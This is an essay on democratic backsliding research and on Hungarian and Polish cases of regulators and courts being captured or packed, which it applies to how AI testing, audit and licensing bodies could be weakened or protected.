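# What Democratic Backsliding Research Teaches About Protecting AI Oversight Institutions

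## How elected governments weaken the bodies that check them

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by elected governments. Unlike the leaders of a coup, these governments won power in an election, and they usually keep holding elections. They weaken institutions such as courts, legislatures and the press, as well as bodies that few voters think about, such as audit offices, regulators and statistical agencies. Political scientists have studied the process most closely in countries such as Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Venezuela.

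Research on democratic backsliding is relevant to the newer bodies that test, audit or regulate companies developing advanced artificial intelligence. Most of these bodies are small and only a few years old, and governments can often change their leaders, budgets and duties easily. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, lost directors and stopped publishing its model assessments in 2026. Governments have weakened many older bodies despite their stronger legal protection.

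### Erosion by lawful steps

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) gives the usual definition of backsliding as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of any political institution that sustains an existing democracy. Because that definition is broad enough to include military coups, Bermeo divided backsliding into six varieties. Three had become rarer since the Cold War: open-ended coups, elected leaders suspending the constitution all at once, and crude fraud on election day. The other three had persisted or grown: coups whose leaders promised elections, incumbents manipulating elections long before polling day, and "executive aggrandizement," in which elected executives remove the checks on their own power one at a time.

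Executive aggrandizement is defined by changes that each go through a vote of some kind, or a decree by a freely elected official, so that the leader can present them as the people's will. Turkey is one of Nancy Bermeo's main examples. In a 2010 referendum, voters approved two dozen constitutional changes, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges and control the board that disciplines them. Within six months, more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

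Legal scholars have studied this process in more detail, in both constitutional and ordinary law. David Landau's *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013) describes how a government with a large enough majority can amend or replace the constitution to make itself harder to remove and check. Ozan Varol's *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015) examines ordinary law. Libel suits, tax prosecutions, election rules and judicial review all exist in healthy democracies, but a government can use any of them against its rivals while appearing to act legally.

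*Autocratic Legalism* (2018), by Kim Lane Scheppele, who has written extensively about Hungary, describes elected leaders who use their mandate and a series of legal changes to escape constraint. Scheppele had earlier used the term "Frankenstate" for a state assembled from legal parts that each work tolerably well in some other democracy. When a foreign critic objects to one of the parts, the government points to a respectable country that already has it. *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (2018), by Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg, describes "constitutional retrogression", a slow, simultaneous decay of competitive elections, the rights to speak and associate, and the rule of law. Many of the measures involved look harmless or defensible alone, so Huq and Ginsburg judge them by their combined effect.

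A hypothetical case shows how separate changes add up. A country's national audit office publishes its findings on government spending, and parliament chooses the office's five board members by a two-thirds vote. The government lowers the board's retirement age from 70 to 65, to match the rest of the civil service, and three members leave. The parties cannot agree on successors, and after the seats have been empty for a year, parliament lets a simple majority fill them. Then an audit report turns out to contain an embarrassing error, and a new law gives the finance ministry ninety days to check the facts in any report before it is published.

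Each of these laws has a sensible reason and probably a precedent abroad. But the retirement rule empties seats, and the simple-majority rule lets the government fill them without opposition votes. Either rule would be harmless without the other, but together they give the government a majority of the board. The fact-checking law then gives it three months' warning of anything the two remaining members might write. A court that reviews the laws one at a time will find each of them lawful.

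Bermeo largely accepts the objection that changing the rules of public bodies is part of what people elect governments to do. Established democracies revise such laws routinely, a bad motive is hard to prove, and some of the institutions under attack do shield corrupt politicians or ruthless media owners. For the same reasons, resistance is hard to organise. Changes to an electoral commission are too technical to draw mass protests, and a government can dismiss the jurists who do object as a special interest. Somer and McCoy (2026) observe in *Alarm or Caution?* that people who agree that democracy is in danger often disagree about how urgent the danger is and which methods to use.

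Voters do sometimes punish this behaviour when they can see it. *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* covers 105 elections since 1990 in which leaders who had been eroding democracy sought another term. Leaders were more likely to lose when voters could easily recognise their actions as undemocratic, but the breadth of the erosion had no systematic link to defeat. Voters are therefore less likely to punish a leader for weakening an audit office or a safety regulator, since hardly any of them could say how its board is appointed. Democratic survival also depends partly on luck. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs democracies that survived such leaders with similar ones that did not, and traces survival to the leaders' own policy blunders and miscalculations.

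### Which checks go first

The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, at the University of Gothenburg has the largest body of data on democratic backsliding. Its country experts rate hundreds of features of politics, such as censorship or the independence of the high court, and V-Dem combines the ratings into indices.

Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, used the ratings to find out which indicators of democracy decline first. They followed 31 indicators through all 69 completed episodes of substantial decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. They grouped the indicators into horizontal accountability (courts, legislatures and other state bodies), diagonal accountability (the media and civil society) and vertical accountability (voters and parties). They then compared the indicators in pairs and counted one as declining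 later if it stood higher than the other in more than half of the observed states. An indicator's score is the number of indicators that decline later than it does minus the number that decline earlier, so a higher score means an earlier decline.

Checks by state institutions weakened first, then the media and civil society, and elections last. The researchers had expected the press and civil society to weaken first, as in Juan Linz's classic account of how democracies collapsed between the wars. A later version of the study, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), reports the same order for 63 episodes up to 2022. Since 1994, when elected leaders replaced soldiers as the usual cause of backsliding, courts and other state checks have tended to weaken even earlier. Countries with long democratic experience are a partial exception. Their governments tended to target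 journalists, academics and civil society sooner, and their formal institutions held out longer.

Three indicators fell earlier in democracies that eventually broke down than in those that survived: the legislature's ability to investigate, the autonomy of the election authority, and "executive oversight", V-Dem's item for scrutiny of the executive by bodies other than the legislature. Executive oversight is about as close as the dataset comes to measuring audit offices and ombudsmen. Only 7 of the 69 democracies survived, so the comparison rests on very few surviving cases.

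The general ordering is also somewhat uncertain. The method infers timing from levels, so an indicator that was already low at the start can be mistaken for one that declined early. V-Dem also scores election-specific items only in election years, which could make some damage to elections appear later than it happened. Neither problem seems big enough to reverse the result, but it is safer to conclude that courts and oversight bodies tend to weaken early than to rely on any exact sequence.

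### The dispute over measurement

All of this evidence depends on expert judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Little and Meng asked whether the experts had simply become more pessimistic. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for some experts being harsher than others, but assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. Little and Meng doubted this assumption, given how much the press now writes about democratic decline, so they turned to indicators that any competent observer should code the same way.

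Little and Meng found few signs of a global decline in the indicators they examined. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, 234 leaders reached the end of their last permitted term; 60 made a serious attempt to stay on and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over the years. The press figures were mixed, with more journalists in jail since the early 2000s and fewer murdered since about 2008. Little and Meng allowed that leaders might have moved to subtler methods that such indicators miss, but thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed this.

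Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that if experts had become more pessimistic in general, most countries' scores should have fallen together. Between 2012 and 2022, however, V-Dem recorded clear declines in 32 countries, clear gains in 11, and no significant change in more than 100. The researchers also checked whether experts had lowered their own earlier scores. Fewer than 1.4 per cent had changed any score since 2019, and those who had showed no tendency towards pessimism. This second test is weaker than it looks, because an expert can become more pessimistic about the present without revising the scores for 2012. The researchers conceded that if all the experts on a country became stricter together, V-Dem's model probably could not correct for it.

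Their criticism of the alternative is harder to answer. Little and Meng's summary index counts term limits as a constraint on the executive, yet Rafael Correa in Ecuador abolished term limits to extend his rule, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey adopted them as part of centralising power. The data are also incomplete, with 43 per cent of the country-years missing a quarter or more of the indicators. The index's twelve components cover suffrage, election results, party competition and constitutional rules about the leader's tenure, but none records whether a court or a regulator can act freely. A government could therefore fill every oversight body with loyalists without changing the index, at least until the next election.

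A middle position seems about right for the global average. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) trained a model to predict the existing indices from observable facts. It found that backsliding started later and was milder than some of those indices suggest, with either no change or, at most, a modest decline.

In the newest figures, the size of the global decline in democracy depends on how countries are averaged. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries declining and 18 improving, compared with 12 declining and 27 improving in 2005. When countries are weighted by population, the average level of democracy is back to where it was in 1978. When every country counts equally, it is back to its 1995 level, about 10 per cent below the 2012 peak. V-Dem's steering committee, releasing the same data, pointed out that most countries were about as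 democratic in 2025 as in 2015, although more had declined than improved.

In 2025, the United States fell further than any other country on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1 and includes checks on the executive. Its score went from 0.75 to 0.57 (with an uncertainty range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the new score), the biggest one-year drop in US records going back to 1789. Constraints on the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression declined most, while election scores barely changed. This fits the usual order, in which checks weaken before elections do, but the election-specific scores for 2025 still describe the 2024 election, so they could hardly have changed.

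The world average is perhaps the least important part of the debate for anyone interested in agencies. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, a reply to their critics, Little and Meng (2024) wrote that everyone involved agrees some countries are backsliding. Their original article named Hungary and Venezuela.

### Weakening an agency without touching its powers

The invented audit office lost its function through changes in the law, but a government can get a similar result without them. *Structural Deregulation*, a 2021 Harvard Law Review article by Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs, describes how a US president can do this to federal agencies. It identifies five capacities that an agency needs to do its job: staffing, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation.

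Staffing is the most obvious of the five targets. A government leaves posts unfilled, or moves an office to another city and waits for people to resign. Leadership suffers when the top job stays vacant or passes between acting heads, who seldom start anything that takes three years to finish. Resources can shrink through budget cuts or reassignment. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Structural Deregulation* page mentions both "busywork" and shifting an agency's resources elsewhere. An agency loses expertise when decision-makers stop listening to its specialists, who then look for employers who will. Reputation is the least tangible target, but an agency that ministers have called incompetent for years will struggle to recruit, win its budget and persuade anyone of its findings.

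Freeman and Jacobs contrast this with ordinary deregulation, in which a government repeals a particular rule. Repeal is public, affects only that rule, and gives opponents a specific decision to challenge in court. An article in Lawfare, a US outlet on law and national security, adds that a later administration can undo a repeal fairly easily, whereas lost institutional memory is very hard to restore, and that courts tend to act too late. Often there is no single decision for a judge to review, because managers weaken the agency through a series of smaller ones, such as a hiring freeze, then a reorganisation, then a cut to the travel budget.

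A weakness of the concept is that every government reorganises and economises, so one vacancy or one lean budget is poor evidence on its own. The evidence is stronger when several of the five capacities decline together, and stronger still when the agency stops producing work that the government had reason to dislike.

### Capture and independence

Political capture means that the government of the day controls a formally independent body. Industry capture means that a regulator or auditor serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. The usual defences against one can fail to prevent the other, or make it worse. Long terms and a ban on ministerial instructions limit political pressure, but they have no effect on an inspector who hopes to work for the inspected company next year. A minister with the power to dismiss regulators could remove those who have grown too close to their industry,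 but could also remove those who have annoyed the government. The two kinds of capture also occur together, most easily where a government wants an industry to grow fast and appoints regulators who share the industry's view of the obstacles to growth.

A related distinction is between formal independence, which is a body's legal freedom from instruction, and actual independence, which is how freely it acts. A body can have either without the other. A chairman with a guaranteed six-year term may resign after one unfriendly telephone call, while an office with no legal protection may publish what it likes for decades because ministers find its credibility useful. Researchers know more about formal independence because they can measure it from statutes. Actual independence is visible mainly when a body has something unwelcome to report.

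### Three kinds of AI oversight body

None of the studies above examined an AI body. Most concern courts and elections, so applying their findings to AI oversight is an inference that could be wrong in several ways. Courts have constitutional standing and a legal profession to defend them, while a testing institute may have a few hundred staff and no public following. Developers also release new models every few months, so a two-year vacancy that a court could withstand might make an AI body mostly useless. For both reasons, AI bodies are probably easier to weaken than courts, though nobody has measured this.

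AI oversight bodies also differ a good deal in what they can force a developer to do, and these powers determine which older institutions they can fairly be compared with.

| Kind of body | What it can compel | What it cannot compel | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute, such as CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute | Usually nothing; it tests what developers agree to share and may publish the results | Access to a model, or a delay to its release | Agencies in Argentina and Brazil that only measure |
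| Private auditor, including the proposed independent verification organisations, which a government would accredit | Whatever its contract or a law on compulsory audits provides; it can also refuse to endorse a safety claim | Evidence beyond those terms, or a change to the model | Private auditors in other industries |
| Licensing authority | Evidence before approval, and a halt, since the activity is illegal without a licence | Candour from applicants who know the technology better than it does | Nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan |

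A testing institute has little besides its findings and reputation, so a government can silence it just by stopping it from publishing. An auditor is vulnerable to its client, who may choose, pay and replace it. A licensing authority can stop a company outright, so both the company and a government focused on growth have a strong reason to want friendly people running it. In the United States and the European Union, licensing of advanced AI models is still a proposal.

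The EU's AI Office fits none of the three rows well. It can demand information from developers and fine them, but developers do not need its approval to release a model. In that respect it resembles an ordinary economic regulator, the kind of body that governments in Hungary, Mexico and the United States have replaced, abolished or brought under the president's control.

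## Hungary: replacing regulators by lawful means

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won Hungary's April 2010 election with a small Christian Democratic ally. Together they took 53 per cent of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats in the single-chamber parliament, just over the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution without opposition votes. In *Special Feature*, an essay on Hungary's constitutional politics, Sadurski (2026) recalls that Orbán called the result a "revolution at the voting booths" and treated it as a mandate for sweeping constitutional change. Parliament amended the old constitution about a dozen times in a year, then replaced it with the Fundamental Law, which took effect on 1 January 2012.

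### The Constitutional Court and the ordinary judges

The Constitutional Court had eleven seats in 2010 and could strike down any statute. A committee with one member from each parliamentary party nominated its judges, and two-thirds of parliament had to elect them, so no party could choose judges alone. In July 2010 the new majority gave the parties committee places in proportion to their seats in parliament, which allowed Fidesz to both nominate and elect judges on its own.

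Parliament limited the court's jurisdiction after the government lost a case. In October 2010 the court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on large severance payments to public employees. Within a month parliament had amended the constitution and passed the tax again. Under the amendment, the court could review budget and tax laws only on a few grounds, including human dignity, personal data and freedom of religion. The list left out property and equal treatment, the grounds on which a taxpayer would normally rely. The Fundamental Law kept the restriction for as long as public debt exceeds half of national income, and debt has stayed above that level ever since.

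In 2011 parliament enlarged the Constitutional Court from eleven seats to fifteen and elected five judges, four to the new seats and one to a vacancy. Including two judges elected in 2010, Fidesz had now chosen seven of the fifteen, and by 2013 it had chosen a majority. The Fundamental Law also lengthened judges' terms from nine years to twelve. The government had a reasonable argument for a larger court, since from 2012 individuals could bring complaints against the judgments of ordinary courts. But the same reform ended the right of any citizen to challenge a law without being personally affected by it. A further amendment in 2013 barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments, so parliament could shield a measure from the court by writing it into the constitution.

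In January 2012, Hungary lowered the compulsory retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. The change removed about 270 judges within a year, roughly one in ten, and a disproportionate share of them were senior. The government said that it was aligning judges' retirement age with that of other public employees and making room for younger lawyers. Hungary's Constitutional Court annulled the rule that July. In November, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) accepted that both aims could be legitimate but ruled that the change was unlawful age discrimination, partly because it was so abrupt. Judges could then return to work, but a former court president got that position back only if it was still vacant.

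### The data protection commissioner

The quickest way to pack an oversight body is to create a new one, because the sitting majority can then fill every post, according to *Time, Space and Information* (Rogers, 2025), a study for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. Hungary's data protection office is an example. András Jóri became commissioner in September 2008 for a six-year term. Parliament could dismiss him by a two-thirds vote, but only on narrow grounds such as a conflict of interest, a criminal conviction or failing to do the job for more than 90 days. Fidesz had enough votes to dismiss him, but none of the grounds applied.

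Parliament abolished the office instead. A law of July 2011 created a National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, and a transitional provision of the Fundamental Law ended Jóri's term on 31 December 2011, almost three years early. The next day Attila Péterfalvi began a nine-year term as head of the new authority. The president of the republic had appointed him on the prime minister's proposal, whereas parliament had elected Jóri.

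Jóri had ruled that the government's questionnaires to citizens broke data protection law because the forms could link people's opinions to their names and addresses. Legal proceedings over the questionnaires ended after he left, according to the Hungarian Government's *Tibor Navracsics wins lawsuit against András Jóri in court of second instance*. These events suggest, but do not prove, that the government abolished the office to get rid of him. The same reform also merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one and gave the new data protection authority the power to impose fines, which the commissioner had lacked.

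*Commission v Hungary* (CJEU 2014, case C-288/12) sets out Hungary's formal defence. The government argued that independence meant freedom from instructions while doing the work, and that both the old office and the new authority had it. It also argued that EU law let countries choose the form of the authority, so a change of form was an objective reason to change the person in charge. It added that Jóri had in any case opposed the new model and said he would not lead it. Much of this is sensible, because governments need to be able to reorganise public bodies and an incumbent cannot have a veto over every reform.

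### The test of "complete independence"

The EU's 1995 data protection directive required supervisory authorities to act "with complete independence". The CJEU interpreted that phrase in three cases. In the first, against Germany (C-518/07, 2010), regional governments had powers of scrutiny over the authorities that supervised private companies. The Court held that the risk of political influence was enough to breach the directive, even without proof that any government had interfered, because officials might adjust their decisions to what their overseers would want ("prior compliance") and because the public had to be able to trust their impartiality.

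Austria's authority (C-614/10, 2012) was a closer case, since its members were legally free from instructions. But the member who managed its daily business was a federal official with a superior, its staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had a right to information about its work. Peers (2014), commenting on the Hungarian judgment, describes the Austrian problem as a possible appearance of partiality. Freedom from instructions was therefore necessary but not sufficient, which defeated Hungary's main argument about eighteen months before its own case was decided.

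In the Hungarian case the Court applied the same reasoning to dismissal. If a government could end a term early whenever it liked, the official would face that threat from the first day, which would encourage prior compliance. It made no difference that the government acted through a reorganisation, since a government could always arrange one. Countries could redesign their authorities, but they had to let the incumbent finish the term unless grounds already in the law allowed earlier removal. The Court also noted that the old and new bodies had essentially identical tasks and that the new one had taken over the commissioner's open files. The *Annual report 2021* of the successor authority, known by its Hungarian initials NAIH, also finds "no real break" in 2012.

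Jóri did not get his job back. Hungary had told the Court that the only remedy was to dismiss Péterfalvi, which would repeat the offence against a second official. The judges replied that their task in such a case was only to declare whether a country had broken the law, and that the remedy was a question of complying with the judgment. They refused Hungary's request to rule that Péterfalvi's term was unaffected, but did not order Jóri's reinstatement. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* read the refusal as implying that Jóri should return. The European Commission had opened its case within three weeks of his removal, but when the judgment came on 8 April 2014, less than six months of his original term remained.

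The most immediate effect of EU pressure was to make the authority's new head harder to dismiss. The Commission had objected that the new law offered too many ways to remove the head early, and Hungary narrowed them in April 2012.

The test is limited because it restricts how governments influence and remove officials but has much less to do with how they choose them. A government that abolishes an office and appoints someone reliable to its successor for nine years breaks the rule only once, when the old official leaves. After that, the rule protects the new official. (The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but does not use the word "complete".) Péterfalvi was not an obvious loyalist, since he had been commissioner himself from 2001 to 2007. In its most disputed finding, his authority reported in 2022 that the state had used Pegasus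 spyware lawfully in the cases it examined. That may have been correct, given how much surveillance Hungarian law allows.

### The Media Council and Klubrádió

The Media Council, which licenses radio and television stations, is a clearer case of capture. Parliament created it in 2010 inside a new media authority. The prime minister appointed the authority's head, who also chaired the council, to a nine-year term. A committee that Fidesz controlled nominated the other four members, and parliament elected them, also for nine years. The governing side chose all five members, and Fidesz again filled the four seats alone when they came up in 2019.

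Ministers answered foreign critics by pointing to similar provisions in other EU countries. Most lists of good practice would include both a nine-year term and election by two-thirds of parliament. The two-thirds rule usually protects a regulator by forcing parties to compromise, and long terms usually protect it because members join at different times under different governments. In Hungary one party held two-thirds of parliament and filled every seat on the regulator at once, so neither safeguard could work.

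The party could also fill the post for a new full term before the old one ended. The council's second chair, Monika Karas, resigned in 2021, about a year before her term ended and some months before the 2022 election. Her successor, András Koltay, began a new nine-year term, which would have kept him in office until 2030 whoever won the election.

In 2011 the council put out to tender the frequency used by Klubrádió, a Budapest talk station often critical of Orbán. The terms favoured music over talk, and the council awarded the frequency to a little-known company. Klubrádió sued and won several rulings. Meanwhile it broadcast on temporary licences of about two months, which made it hard to sell advertising. At one stage the council rejected its bid because nobody had signed the blank backs of the pages. The station eventually obtained another frequency, with a seven-year licence that ran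 to 14 February 2021.

In September 2020 the council refused to renew Klubrádió's licence. The station had repeatedly broken administrative rules, chiefly by filing late reports on its programme quotas, and the council said the law ruled out renewal after repeated breaches. A Budapest court upheld the decision, and Klubrádió went off the air and continued online. The council then rejected its bid in the new tender for the same frequency, citing faults in the programme plan and the company's finances. The European Commission took Hungary to the CJEU in July 2022, calling the treatment disproportionate and discriminatory, but by then the station had been off the air for well over a year.

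The council could act against Klubrádió without banning it for its opinions. It wrote the tender conditions, decided which mistakes disqualified an applicant and let time pass, and it gave each decision a legal reason that a court could uphold. A licensing authority for AI would have much the same discretion, because any safety application detailed enough to be useful will contain some mistakes. It could punish a developer the government disliked, or approve a favoured one with worse defects, without formally breaking its rules.

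### Long terms after the 2026 election

n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026) reports that Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, defeated Fidesz on 12 April 2026 and won 141 of 199 seats, more than the 133 needed for a two-thirds majority. Sadurski points out that the electoral system turned Tisza's 54 per cent of the vote into about 70 per cent of the seats, almost exactly as it had for Fidesz in 2022.

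The new majority soon began ending officials' terms. In June, parliament passed a media law by 145 votes to 39, with the far-right Mi Hazánk party in support and Fidesz against. The law ended the mandates of all Media Council members and the heads of public broadcasting, according to InternetUA's *Парламент Угорщини схвалив поправку до закону про ЗМІ* (2026), so Koltay lost the council's chair. On 1 July he also lost the leadership of the media authority, on Magyar's proposal, according to Molnár's *Magyar Péter javaslatára felmentik az NMHH elnökét* (2026).

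A constitutional amendment of 13 July then cut short the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz legislators had elected. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by a Polish research institute, also describes a June amendment that limits prime ministers to eight years and applies retroactively, so Orbán cannot return as prime minister. Sulyok signed the July amendment and stepped down, saying the letter of the law left him no choice, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). The July package also introduced age limits for constitutional judges, a method with a precedent in 2012.

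The next regulator affected is the competition authority, whose head, Csaba Balázs Rigó, began a second six-year term in March 2026, a few weeks before the election. A Tisza bill would end his term on 1 January 2027, and Magyar announced it by saying that more "puppets" of the old system were leaving (infoGyőr, 2026, *Magyar Péter*). Parliament is due to consider the bill urgently on 7 December (Ancsy, 2026, *A GVH és a Versenytanács elnökének leváltásáról is tárgyal a parlament hétfőn*). *A rendszerváltásnak a Gazdasági Versenyhivatalig is el kell érnie* (Cseres, 2026), an opinion piece by a law professor, argues that the authority helped the Orbán system build its economic power and asks how to make the authority truly independent.

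| Official | Post | Start of term | Due to end | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| András Jóri | Data protection commissioner | 2008 | September 2014 | December 2011 |
| András Baka | Supreme Court president | 2009 | June 2015 | December 2011 |
| András Koltay | Head of the media authority | 2021 | 2030 | July 2026 |
| Tamás Sulyok | President of the republic | 2024 | 2029 | July 2026 |
| Csaba Balázs Rigó | Head of the competition authority | March 2026 | 2032 | January 2027, if the bill passes |

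In Hungary, long terms could protect an official against a government with an ordinary majority, but not against a hostile two-thirds majority. Four of these five terms ended early after such a majority arrived, whichever party had made the appointment, and Rigó's will too if the bill passes. This qualifies the view that long terms protect whoever fills the seats first, which Hungary had seemed to support clearly before April 2026. If Tisza had won nine fewer seats, it would have taken office with Fidesz's choices running the media authority until 2030 and sitting on the Constitutional Court even longer. Poland's government was in roughly that position after 2023, when it faced a captured constitutional court and lacked the votes to replace its judges.

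The two-thirds rule did constrain Fidesz for a while. After losing by-elections in 2015, the party fell just short of two-thirds, and in 2016 it needed the votes of a small opposition party to elect four constitutional judges. But the safeguard was fragile because Hungary's electoral system can turn little more than half the vote into a two-thirds majority, and in 2014 it did so with only 45 per cent. The length of a term probably matters less than how often one party can change the rules governing it, and whether that party also picks the first officeholders. A new AI regulator is especially exposed to one party picking its first officeholders, since the government in office when it is created normally fills every seat at once.

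Observers disagree about whether Magyar is repairing these bodies or capturing them again. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls the dismissal of Sulyok and of Péter Polt, president of the Constitutional Court, perilous but necessary. The case for necessity is strong, because leaving captured regulators in place until 2030 would reward the party that captured them. Rogers warns that holdovers obstruct reform and that new governments are tempted to keep the enlarged powers they inherit. Rogers also cites research finding that nearly 90 per cent of recovering democracies had not regained their earlier level within five years.

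The replacements will provide better evidence. The draft media law provided for boards with equal representation and open competitions for senior posts. Fidesz offered neither in 2010. Serdült (2026), in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, judged that the draft followed European practice in many details but still let a few political appointees override the safeguards. Even well-chosen successors will know that two governments in sixteen years have ended regulators' terms early. The CJEU's ruling on Jóri covered only data protection, but the court's concern about prior compliance applies to these successors too, at least whenever one party holds two-thirds of parliament.

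## Poland: packing a constitutional court and trying to repair it

Law and Justice (PiS), a national-conservative party, won a majority of seats in Poland's election of 25 October 2015, but fell well short of the two-thirds that let Fidesz rewrite Hungary's constitution. It still gained control of the Constitutional Tribunal within fourteen months, using ordinary laws and the help of an allied president. Court packing means changing a court's size, membership or appointment rules to give the government a friendly majority. Poland's constitution fixes the Tribunal at fifteen judges, so the dispute was over who held the seats.

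### Five seats in 2015

The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects each judge for a single nine-year term, and the judge then takes an oath before the president. Five terms were due to end in late 2015. In June the outgoing majority, led by the centrist Civic Platform, passed an act with a transitional clause that let it fill all five seats. It elected five judges on 8 October, in that parliament's last session, although two of the seats would not become vacant until December, when a new parliament would be sitting.

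PiS deputies challenged the clause before the Tribunal, then withdrew the case once they had won the election and could change the law themselves. A week later Civic Platform deputies filed the same challenge to their own act, presumably hoping for a ruling that would save at least some of the October judges. The European Court of Human Rights recounts what followed in *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021). On 25 November the new Sejm declared that the election of the October judges had no legal effect, citing no legal basis, and on 2 December it elected five judges of its own. President Andrzej Duda, who had not sworn in any of the October judges, swore in four of the new ones that night.

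The Tribunal ruled on 3 December that the parliament in office on the day a seat falls vacant has the right to fill it. The outgoing parliament could therefore fill three of the five seats, and the new one could fill two.

| Seats | Elected by the old Sejm, 8 October | Tribunal's ruling on that election | Elected by the new Sejm, 2 December | Who eventually sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, vacant from 6 November | Hauser, Jakubecki, Ślebzak | Valid | Cioch, Morawski, Muszyński | The December judges, from December 2016 |
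| Two, vacant from 2 and 8 December | Sitek, Sokala | Invalid | Pszczółkowski, Przyłębska | The December judges, from January 2016 |

The Tribunal also held that the president must swear in a validly elected judge at once, because any discretion would give him a say in choosing the court. Duda's office answered that he could not swear in the October judges, since he had already sworn in five others. The Tribunal could not force him. In January 2016 it concluded that it could review laws but not the Sejm's resolutions electing particular judges, so it could not annul the December elections either. The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, admitted the two judges who had valid seats and kept out the other three, whom Poles call *dublerzy*, or understudies.

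The oath decided who could sit on the Tribunal, although it had looked like a formality. An official could likewise block any appointment that needs their cooperation at the last step, if nobody can compel them to act.

PiS had a real grievance because Civic Platform had tried to take two seats it had no right to fill. The Batory Foundation agrees in *The draft law on the Polish Constitutional Court* (2023) that Civic Platform could lawfully elect only three judges. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland’s constitutional tribunal dispute?*, reports PiS's view that it was correcting a defeated party's attempt to entrench its influence, and that the Tribunal had no jurisdiction over appointments. The Tribunal's leaders had also advised on drafting the June act. They stood aside from the case for that reason, according to Verfassungsblog, and a panel of only five judges decided it.

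But PiS cancelled five elections when only two were improper. If it had filled only the two December seats, it would have broken no rule, and expiring terms would have given it a majority on the Tribunal by about the end of 2019. It was unwilling to govern for four years under a court that its opponents had mostly chosen.

### Procedural laws and unpublished judgments

On 22 December 2015 the Sejm rewrote the Tribunal's procedure. Most cases now needed at least thirteen judges and a two-thirds majority. Rzepliński recognised only twelve judges, even after he admitted the two in January, so the Tribunal could not sit in these cases unless he also admitted the understudies. The Tribunal also had to hear cases in the order they arrived, so a challenge to any new law would wait behind all the older cases.

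The Tribunal refused to apply the new rules while it was reviewing them. On 9 March 2016 its twelve judges sat as a "full bench", which they took to mean every judge able to sit, and struck down the whole act. Prime Minister Beata Szydło then refused to publish the judgment. Under the constitution, the Tribunal's rulings take effect on publication, so the government could treat this one as if it did not exist. The government printed it in June 2018, with a note that the Tribunal had issued it unlawfully and that the act was no longer in force. An AI testing institute would have the same weakness if it relied on a ministry to publish its findings.

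Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. New laws had created the post of acting president of the Tribunal and required its holder to assign cases to every judge Duda had sworn in. Julia Przyłębska, who held one of the two valid December seats, took the post and admitted the three understudies. She then became the Tribunal's president through an assembly called and held on the same day. One judge was absent, and eight of the fourteen present refused to vote without him. The other six voted, and three of them were understudies.

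From then on, the Tribunal reliably sided with PiS. In December 2019 two PiS politicians moved straight from the Sejm to the bench, as Review of Democracy's *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) recounts. In 2020 the Tribunal sharply restricted abortion, and in 2021 it rejected the primacy of EU law.

### The National Council of the Judiciary

PiS used a slower method on the ordinary courts. The National Council of the Judiciary selects candidates for judicial posts, and the president then appoints them. The constitution requires fifteen of the council's twenty-five members to be "chosen from amongst the judges" but does not say who chooses them. Other judges did so until a law passed in December 2017 gave the choice to the Sejm, and in 2018 the PiS majority filled all fifteen places. Bodnar (2026), in *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland*, calls this the "primary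 sin" of the PiS reforms. Bodnar tried to undo the change as justice minister, so he is not a neutral witness, but European courts have repeatedly found the same defect.

The new council's involvement left more than two thousand judicial appointments and promotions open to legal challenge. Poles call these judges "neo-judges". Many are ordinary professionals who applied in the only way available. They have since decided a huge number of divorce, debt and criminal cases, and the damage became harder to reverse with every year the council kept working.

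### What the European courts changed

Poland had an external anchor, meaning a treaty, foreign court or international body that imposes consequences for weakening an institution. The first direct ruling on the Tribunal came from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg on 7 May 2021. Xero Flor, a turf grower, had sought full compensation from the state for damage by wild game, and one of the understudies, Mariusz Muszyński, had sat on the panel that dealt with its constitutional complaint. The court's *Election to Constitutional Court irregular, rendering bench unlawful* (2021) reports its unanimous finding that the company had not been heard by a "tribunal established by law".

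Przyłębska replied that the Strasbourg court had no legal basis for its ruling (Notes from Poland, *Poland's constitutional court not a tribunal established by law, rules ECHR*, 2021). In November 2021 the Tribunal declared the relevant article of the European Convention partly incompatible with the Polish constitution. Muszyński stayed until his term ran out in December 2024.

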